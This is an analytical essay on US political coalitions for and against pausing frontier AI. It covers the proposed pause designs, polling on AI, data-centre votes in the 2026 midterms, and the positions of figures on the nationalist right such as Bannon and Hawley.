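# Political coalitions for and against pausing frontier AI development

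## What is a pause on frontier AI, and whose consent does it need?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a frontier system in 2026, while GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. A pause is a binding halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, either for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Researchers have publicly called for one since March 2023. By autumn 2026, members of the United States Congress had written similar demands into bills, and the head of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, was asking for a milder measure he calls pacing. These proposals would stop different activities and need different people's consent, so a politician's promise to "stop AI" may mean very little or a great deal.

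### Why a pause is possible at all

A pause on frontier AI could stop training while allowing inference to continue. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model for months and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. A government could stop training because it takes so much equipment that only a few firms can do it, and an operation of that size would be hard to disguise. In an interview with Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, on more than 100,000 chips at a single site in Texas that is larger than Central Park.

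The supply of chips is narrower still. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed using this bottleneck for what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, so that people could keep using existing models. Members of the group point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a single lithography machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, which suggests that a spy agency would easily notice one.

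The plan has two weaknesses. Fithian concedes that engineers are still developing the tools for checking what a chip is doing. The hardware bottleneck also weakens over time, because developers learn to train equally good models on less hardware. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's 2023 survey of the arguments, argued that as a result, a state that can police supercomputers today would one day have to police laptops. The hardwired-pause group thinks a halt could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training gets cheaper. Holliday guessed that the hardest part of the plan would be finding the political will to carry it out.

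### Five proposals

| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed training pause | Training of models above a set level | A fixed period, from six months to about ten years | For a few months, the leading companies; for years, legislatures, presidents and rival states |
| Pause until safety rules exist | Development of more capable models | Until a regulator has rules in force | A legislature and a president, then the officials who write the rules |
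| Superintelligence ban | Building AI that outperforms humans across most domains | Lastingly, in some versions with conditions for lifting it | A legislature and a president; rival states too, if it is to hold worldwide |
| Data-centre moratorium | Construction of new large computing sites | Until lawmakers end it | Local or state authorities on their own ground; Congress and the president nationwide |
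| Pacing | Nothing outright; limits and checks slow the work | As long as the limits apply | Companies, if voluntary; a legislature and a president, if binding; rival states, if the limits are to reach them |

A short timed pause is the easiest of these to explain, but few people who have thought hard about it have defended it. In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing among people who all considered AI dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could find nobody to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most of the debaters expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended (the debaters called this a compute overhang). And a company or country that kept its word would lose ground to one that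 did not.

Some of them preferred to delay the pause until just before dangerous AI arrives, and to make it slightly shorter than the lead over the nearest rival. With a two-year lead over China, the West could stop for almost two years. The leading company could in theory do this without anyone else's consent, but nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive, or how long the lead is. For a ten-year pause, by contrast, Holliday's group studies only the case in which the United States and China both want to stop, each on condition that it can verify the other has. Holliday allows that the United States could pause alone for a while, and that this might get China interested.

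A pause until safety rules exist has no end date, which divides people who otherwise agree. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim favoured a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems readily and hold frontier ones for inspection. Matthew Barnett answered that temporary moratoria tend to become permanent, citing those on atmospheric nuclear tests and several kinds of genetic engineering, though people convinced that AI could kill everyone would find that record encouraging.

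A superintelligence ban is difficult to define. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar that combines such a ban with a pause until rules exist, sets the threshold at matching human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That threshold is much lower, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing systems have reached it.

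A data-centre moratorium stops construction. Companies could still train new models at existing sites, although a long moratorium would eventually leave them short of computing power. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced such a moratorium in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who wants AI stopped, stresses the difference between a data-centre moratorium and a pause on AI in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He argues that voters want a pause and that the way to get one is to target the chips.

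Pacing is the only one of the five that a frontier company's chief executive has put forward as his own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". But according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he also wants Washington to have the power to halt development temporarily for safety reasons, and using that power would mean ordering a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a softer version of pacing in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would first write down the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, then give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources to safer work. They remain unsure whether the benefits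 of pacing outweigh the downsides.

In the United States, any of these that requires a federal law needs a majority of the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A treaty with China needs a president willing to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate. A hostile president can therefore hold up nearly everything in the right-hand column except what companies do voluntarily and what towns and states do on their own land.

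### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The first large public call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that laboratories should use it to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories would not stop quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. The request was narrower than many readers thought, since it did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, as the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained.

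A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810. The early signatories came mostly from technology and research, like the people they were addressing, and the laboratories did not stop. Astral Codex Ten argued that the letter was a compromise so diluted that "nobody really supported it", and that people signed to show sympathy with one of the positions it fell between.

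The Future of Life Institute's next call had a different target and very different signatories. On 22 October 2025, the institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It sets no time limit and is not addressed to anyone, though a prohibition presumably needs a state to impose it.

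Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump and a leading voice of the nationalist right, signed the statement. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies much of modern AI, also signed. The statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of its open letters gives 134,015.

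The statement's brevity helped it attract such an extraordinary list of signatories. It specifies no threshold, agency or penalty, and doesn't say who would judge when the two conditions have been met. Even its signatories read it differently. The press took it for a ban, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and as no more than a demand for adequate safety measures. Bannon and Rice agree on the statement's one sentence, but nobody has yet asked them to agree on a bill. A March 2026 draft of the data-centre bill, from the U.S. Senate (2026), quotes both the letter and the statement in support of a halt to construction, which neither text proposed.

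### Populism, nationalism, capital and accommodation

In 2004 the political scientist Cas Mudde defined populism more narrowly than most people use the word. In his account, it is an ideology that divides society into two camps, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will. He calls it thin because it gives a politician an enemy and a claim to authority but hardly any position on taxes, trade or technology. Populists take those positions from a fuller programme, which may be socialist in one country and nationalist in another.

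Populists can easily cast AI companies as the elite. The 2023 letter said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", and the 2025 statement's demand for public buy-in would suit a populist speech. Its demand for a scientific consensus would suit one less well, because many populists count professors among the elite.

Nationalists put their nation's sovereignty, borders and identity first. They set members of the nation against outsiders, whereas populists set ordinary people against elites. Many parties are both nationalist and populist, and the two views can support opposite positions on AI. Such a party might want to stop a rich domestic AI company out of resentment, but also to let it continue for fear of a foreign rival.

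Capital means the owners and managers of large firms and investment funds, considered as a political actor. The singular noun is a little misleading because their interests can differ. A hardwired pause could cause a chip maker to lose much of its business but would hardly affect a firm that only rents an existing model.

Accommodation is a bargain in which a movement drops or softens its demands on business in return for money, investment, expertise or support. Showing that it happened requires evidence of the exchange as well as the concession. A government that abandons a pause because its scientists have changed their minds has not made such a bargain, nor has a party that lost the vote.

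### Blocking and enacting

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass. A labour bloc of 30 fears for jobs. A nationalist bloc of 20 dislikes the AI companies, but dislikes foreign inspectors even more. A safety bloc of 15 fears that humans will lose control of AI. An industry bloc of 35 opposes restrictions.

The industry bloc moves first, with a bill to cancel all provincial laws on AI. In the United States, where a federal rule would override state laws, this is called preemption. The other three blocs vote against the bill, one to save its job protections, another because it dislikes the companies, and the last to keep local safety rules. The bill fails by 35 to 65. The three blocs form a blocking coalition without having to meet. Even if the whole safety bloc had switched sides, the bill would have had only 50 votes, one short of a majority.

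Now the same 65 members try to pass a pause, which all of them promised at the last election. To do so, they must become an enacting coalition and agree on a text. The first draft provides for a treaty with foreign inspectors, since the safety bloc sees little use in one country stopping alone. The nationalists walk out, leaving 45 votes. The second draft drops the inspectors and ends the pause as soon as a rival state trains a bigger model. The nationalists return, but the safety bloc leaves because it expects that clause to end the pause within weeks, and the draft gets 50 votes. Passage takes 51 votes, and no two of the three blocs have that many, so each bloc can veto any clause. The industry bloc can therefore defeat the pause without winning the argument about AI, by persuading one bloc, or any 15 members, to leave the coalition, and it can offer each of them something different.

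How a pause ends determines who needs a majority later. A six-month pause lapses by itself, so its supporters must assemble 51 votes again to extend it. The data-centre bill's moratorium would instead last until Congress passes another law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the wording quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Once such a measure is law, fifty votes against repeal, cast for any mixture of reasons, can keep it in force. Opponents therefore have good reason to fight an open-ended halt harder at the start than one with an end date.

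## What do voters want?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and most will agree to a pause when a pollster proposes one, but few put AI first when they vote. That weakens any coalition for a pause, because politicians lose little by dropping a popular promise if hardly anyone votes on it. Most voters in the November 2026 midterms had other reasons for their choice, although some commentators took the results as proof that AI had become a priority, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress after many of them campaigned against data centres. The evidence for a revolt against data centres is much stronger than the evidence for a public demand to halt AI.

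### Slowing down and stopping

Polls on AI get their steadiest results when they ask about speed. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran with The Economist around the start of June, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 1% said too slowly. YouGov got nearly the same result in July. Between the two polls, the share saying "too quickly" fell ten points among Republicans and rose six among independents, but party subsamples are small and noisy, so this may not be a trend. Fox News also found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In the same poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, which complicates the case for having it enforce a pause.

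People who think AI is moving too fast might want a total ban or just better inspections. Two polls found that most people prefer caution to speed, but neither offered stopping as an option. In a Gallup poll conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, four in five people would keep safety rules even if AI then developed more slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a similar margin from a Fox News poll that asked people to choose between a careful approach and a rapid one.

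The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, has asked the most direct survey question about one. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported "an immediate pause on development until safety is proven". Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total far more than 100%, so over a third of respondents must have backed both. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, but I suspect many were agreeing to anything that sounded cautious.

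| Poll | Respondents | View | Share | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | Democrats 71%, independents 59%, Republicans 66% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | Adults | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | Democrats 68%, independents 65%, Republicans 56% |
| Gallup, before 2026 | Adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | Democrats 88%, independents 79%, Republicans 79% |
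| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully rather than rapidly | 8 in 10 | Majorities across the board |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Adults | Pause at once until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | – |

### China, jobs and experts

Opponents of a pause usually argue that China would not stop. Fox included that argument in its poll question by describing rapid development as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, and only two in ten voters chose it. In Gallup's question, which didn't mention China, 9% preferred speed. The polls differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the mention of China, but even if that explained the whole gap, a large majority would still favor caution.

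Many Americans also believe the United States has already lost the lead. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in late June which country was more advanced in AI, more people in each party named China than the United States. Only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats, including those who lean towards each party, said the United States was ahead. Voters who think China is ahead might conclude that America must hurry, or that it has no lead left to protect.

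A voter could sensibly support a pause that binds China but reject one that China ignores. Neither Fox nor Gallup distinguished between the two, which would take an experiment that puts each version to a random half of a sample. The Rainey Center, a policy group, has tried something loosely similar with arguments for data centres. The claim that AI will keep America the leading superpower scored 30%. A warning that data centres built in China would let the Chinese government access family photos and passwords scored 24%, slightly less than the argument that data centres make streaming television cheap.

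Fear of job losses is also widespread. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. In May, a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults found that majorities of both younger and older people expected fewer jobs. These predictions don't show what people want done. Somebody who expects to lose a job to AI may prefer retraining or a tax on AI companies to a halt in development.

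Distrust of AI companies seems to give populists an opportunity. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. But when the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of the most advanced AI, the top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, with technology companies fourth. Thoroughly populist and nationalist respondents would be unlikely to choose international scientists. To measure the link between populism and views on AI, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents about both.

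### How many people vote on AI?

Almost no voters named AI as their top issue in June 2026. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked their first and second issues from a list of sixteen. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, the same as taxes and drug abuse. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% and the second choice of 17%.

Five months later the numbers looked very different. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and many others have quoted the combined 56%.

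Much of the rise from 4% to 56% probably comes from the change of question. Puck's respondents could name only two issues, while voters leaving the polls could call any number crucial. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* gives comparable figures from CNN's poll for Democratic House voters. Of these voters, 62% called government corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living, but fewer than three in ten said the same of AI data centres, about as many as for immigration enforcement. CNN also asked for the single most important issue, from a list of six that did not include AI. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that, in early results for all voters, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration. Some of the rise since June was surely real, given months of campaigning about data centres and a series of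 AI-enabled hacks, but nobody knows how many voters would have put AI first.

It is also unclear what question the 56% were answering. Crowell & Moring describe the subject as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Scripps News, reporting very similar results from CBS and CNN, write "AI data centers". If the question covered both AI and data centers, a voter worried only about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried only about human extinction. The narrower wording would limit the question to the facilities themselves. The networks may also have used some of the same interviews, so their agreement should not count as three separate confirmations.

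It seems safe to say, as CBS does, that "most voters" expect AI to do more harm than good, but the claim that two-thirds do is less certain. NDTV Profit attributes that figure to the NBC exit poll and applies it to all voters, while Scripps News gives 65% for Democratic House voters alone. If both figures are right, Republican voters were about as pessimistic about AI as Democratic ones, which is possible but would be surprising.

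### What happened in November

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That left them four short of the 60 senators that most bills need. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Democrats who had campaigned partly on a data-centre moratorium also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

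The local ballot measures are the most direct evidence of what voters would do to the industry. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 of them in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and voters went against the industry on all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. That makes 40 votes against the industry, though Crowell & Moring write "over 40" and NDTV Profit reports 43 cities. Stateline, using another tracker, reported 33 measures passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen uncounted. These are trackers' tallies rather than certified results, and they combine bans, temporary moratoria, limits on energy use and advisory votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* also includes a Kansas prohibition on a type of battery storage in its list.

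Towns chose to hold these votes, often because a developer had arrived, so they are not a representative sample of the country. But national polls found similar opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, and CBS found that most Republicans did too.

Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten of the roughly 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll said they had voted for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and most named the economy or democracy as the country's top issue. This differs from the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Among the poll's Democratic House voters, 95% thought the war with Iran was a mistake, and roughly half thought that neither party could handle AI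 better than the other, or that neither could handle it at all. The winners therefore can't claim much of a mandate for any particular AI policy.

### Data centres and the fear of AI

Krueger's claim that voters really want a pause has some merit. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose local data centres, while those who expect it to help are more open to them. A data centre is also one of the few parts of the industry that a town can vote on, unlike a training run.

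Many voters oppose local data centres, but few say it is because they distrust AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain opposition in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. People may well give their most immediate reason first, but campaigners who assume that every opponent of a data centre wants a pause will badly overestimate their support.

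The same researchers found that opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and that the association remained after they adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This is decent evidence that the issue helped Democrats. It doesn't settle whether opposition to data centres or support for Democrats came first, because Trump had championed data centres, which gave people who turned against him a new reason to dislike the centres.

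HeadTopics' *How Democrats used anger over data centers to flip red states* describes how a group supporting James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, sent mail and digital advertisements to voters within five miles of proposed or approved data centres in Kaufman County. Talarico won the solidly Republican county by one point, but he also won the state by twelve. Without a comparison to similar counties that had no data-centre project, nobody can tell how much the advertisements added to his vote.

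One winner, William Lawrence, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. He took a Republican-held House seat in Michigan. In his first television advertisement of the primary, he warned about "tech billionaires".

Voters' concerns about electricity bills could be addressed without restricting AI development. In a Rainey Center poll, 56% of voters supported Trump's "Ratepayer Protection Pledge", including 65% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, while 14% opposed it. Under the pledge, large technology companies would build their own power plants so that residents' bills did not rise. Companies that kept it could still train larger models, and towns that refuse a data centre may only send it to another state.

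## Does the nationalist right want a pause?

Most Republican voters think AI is advancing too quickly, yet the president they elected has championed it. Several well-known figures of the nationalist right have opposed him on AI since 2025, and they helped defeat a law the AI industry badly wanted. But few of them have called for a pause on frontier AI. Steve Bannon and some religious leaders have endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for a halt to data-centre construction. Otherwise, they mostly want AI companies to protect children and pay for the harm they cause, which companies could do while training larger models.

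### What nationalists dislike about the AI industry

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is a regular meeting of nationalist politicians, writers and activists. JD Vance became prominent partly through his speeches there. About 1,200 people registered for the September 2025 conference in Washington, including many of the Trump administration's staff. Speakers throughout the conference were hostile to AI companies, though for quite different reasons.

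Hawley warned that machines would push aside truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals, while the "tech barons" who built the machines gained more wealth and influence than anyone before them (UnHerd, 2025). He called the result a "caste system". According to his office's summary, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), he also cited one chief executive's forecast that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

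Hawley was more specific about children. He said that Meta's internal documents had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with minors, and he asked for strict technical standards and perhaps age checks. The issue matters to conservatives who otherwise like the technology industry. Later that month, as Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, two parents told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged their 16-year-old son to take his own life.

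The religious objection is to the ambition of the whole project. Hawley used much of his speech to criticise transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*, quotes him as saying that its goal "means replacing common people". He concluded, "We are, when all is said and done, creatures—not gods." Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, had opened the conference by defining conservatism in terms of human dignity, according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*.

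Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who now runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals start from the idea that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, a writer who works on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called building a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon".

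Of these objections, the religious one is the hardest to satisfy with concessions. A company can add age checks, and a government can tax AI profits to support people who lose their jobs. But a believer who thinks building a superior mind is blasphemous has no reason to accept a well-regulated one, and ought to favour a ban on superintelligence.

Religious conservatives don't all draw that conclusion. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing," and asked for it to accelerate responsibly. Five months later the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed the Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence. A person could support both documents by wanting useful AI quickly while opposing superintelligence, but only the second would stop any AI development.

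Catholic leaders have taken a similar line. According to a column by Bernie Sanders, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, in May 2026, that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. Sanders's column also reports that Peter Thiel, a technology investor prominent on the tech right, replied by calling the pope an agent of the Chinese communists.

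Other speakers worried about censorship and what AI would teach. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, warned the conference that AI tutors would raise children on the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area. A company could address this complaint more easily than any of the others, by training a model that sounds conservative.

Bannon and Miller also appealed to loyalty to the nation. In his closing remarks, Bannon said he was not sure that the people in Silicon Valley "are even that dedicated to the United States of America", and that he didn't want them deciding for Americans. Miller compared AI systems to immigrants. He argued that the administration guards the country's physical borders while letting alien minds multiply inside American data centres, where they will take jobs and never assimilate. *MAGA populists call for holy war against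 Big Tech* (2025), a report by The Verge that the Institute for Family Studies republished, opens with Miller confronting Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, who had just ranked technology founders with the Founding Fathers. Miller told Sankar that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

The argument for beating China did not persuade these speakers. Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, said it amounted to giving up everything, including a happier future for one's children. He wanted conservatives to work with labour unions instead, because unions have long experience of confronting new technology.

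NatCon speakers are at the forefront of the movement, however, and may not represent the rest of it. Miller already belonged to the AI safety community and went to the conference to win conservatives over. Allen told Salon in June 2025 that many ordinary conservatives don't know or don't care about AI. Salon also suggested that AI might be part of Bannon's long struggle for influence with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX Bannon wanted Trump to nationalise.

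### How the ten-year ban on state AI laws failed

In 2025 House Republicans put a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's budget bill. The Senate can pass this type of budget bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so the 53 Republican senators could in principle pass it without any Democrats.

The provision attracted so little attention that serious opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. She told Salon the ban was a "poison pill" and "not what President Trump ran on". The Senate softened the text so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. This also tied the ban to federal spending, as the rules for budget bills require.

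Republicans in the states objected next. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and formerly Trump's press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to support a provision that took away "states' powers to protect our citizens". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who also wanted her state to regulate lightly, had just helped to pass a law protecting children from AI-related harms. The Texas legislature's next regular session was two years away, so she could not soon have repaired any damage the provision did.

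In the Senate, Hawley was among the first to demand that the ban be dropped, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly supported the ban, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1.

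If every Democrat wanted the ban removed, four Republican votes would have been enough to remove it. Hawley, Paul and Johnson made three, so Blackburn may have been the deciding vote, which would explain why both Cruz and Bannon worked so hard to win her over. The final count greatly exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because most of its supporters must have voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies both parties, told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

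This was purely a blocking coalition. The governors wanted to keep their powers, Paxton wanted to protect children, and Bannon thought it absurd to free "these tech bros" from rules for a decade. Left-wing Democrats and union leaders also opposed the ban. None of them had to say what an AI law should contain, because defeating the ban left existing state laws in place.

The vote is good evidence that the tech right can't count on Republicans in Congress, and that pressure from nationalist broadcasters can help undo a deal overnight. Beall couldn't remember the technology industry suffering a similar defeat. But the vote is weak evidence of support for a pause. Seventeen of the ban's opponents had endorsed American dominance in AI in the same letter, and anyone who opposed the ban because Washington should not overrule the states has as much reason to oppose a national halt.

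The victory wasn't permanent either, since supporters of preemption can keep proposing it and need to win only once. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month.

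### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, Bannon spoke after Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event around a declaration that humans should stay in charge of AI and that companies should answer for the harm it does. Nearly 300 people attended, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report carried by WKAR. Scripps News lists Blackburn, the Texas Republican Chip Roy, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, the teachers' union president Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco among the other speakers.

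Both men attacked the companies' power. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*), and Sanders complained that the public had had almost no say in the AI revolution. But they disagreed about nearly everything a government would have to do next.

Sanders wanted a law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, along with a treaty between Trump and Xi Jinping. Bannon said Congress would take too long and "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He wanted the United States to "quarantine" its whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party instead of negotiating a treaty. The quarantine would come before rules at home and would bar the transfer of chips, technology and knowledge. He also wanted to "take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back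 to mainland China".

Bannon's plan may make more sense than its critics on the left recognize. If the quarantine worked, the United States could slow down without being overtaken, and it wouldn't need foreign inspectors or have to trust Beijing. Nationalists who would reject a treaty could support that. "We need time," he told the audience, and a country gains time if its rival has no chips. He did not say what the companies would have to stop doing, or for how long. He also insisted that "we're not doomers" and that AI could be a great technology, so he may have wanted something milder than a pause.

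The two plans would also conflict. China is unlikely to negotiate a joint halt with a government that is expelling its citizens and cutting off its chips, so Bannon's first step would probably prevent Sanders's treaty. A treaty with inspectors would require the kind of contact with China that Bannon wants to end.

Executive action is attractive because it needs only the president's consent. But on the day before the Assembly, Trump had described the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Even if Bannon changed Trump's mind, a later president could quickly reverse the order.

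Congress has moved further on restricting chip exports than on slowing AI development. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed for stricter export controls in the annual defence bill after a scandal in November over suspected Chinese intelligence-gathering around the chip maker Nvidia. Nationalists can therefore get part of what Bannon asked for without any restriction on American companies.

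Bannon also accused the AI companies of using public alarm to build "a moat, a cartel". Two weeks later Hawley made much the same charge at a Senate hearing. Some executives had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they could work together on safety. "No, no, no," Hawley answered, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Without an exemption, companies that agreed to slow down might be breaking the law. Populist suspicion of the industry could thus help pass a binding pause but, in the meantime, help prevent a voluntary slowdown.

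### Who has endorsed what

The table shows where leading figures on the American right stood in December 2026. A dash in the second column means the person is not known to have endorsed any of the five proposals.

| Figure | Nearest of the five proposals | In words | In bills or votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, broadcaster | Superintelligence ban; possibly pacing | Signed the 2025 statement; asked for executive action to slow AI | Holds no office |
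| Glenn Beck, Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim | Superintelligence ban | Signed the 2025 statement | Hold no office |
| Geoffrey Miller, professor | Superintelligence ban | Called at NatCon for a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development | Holds no office |
| Josh Hawley, senator | Data-centre moratorium | Called for one on 11 November 2026 | Announced a bill on liability; opposed the ban on state AI laws |
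| Nathaniel Moran, congressman | Pacing | – | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Democrat |
| Marsha Blackburn, senator | – | Spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly | Proposed the amendment that saved state AI laws |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene, former congresswoman | – | Opposed the ban on state AI laws | Had voted for the House bill containing it |
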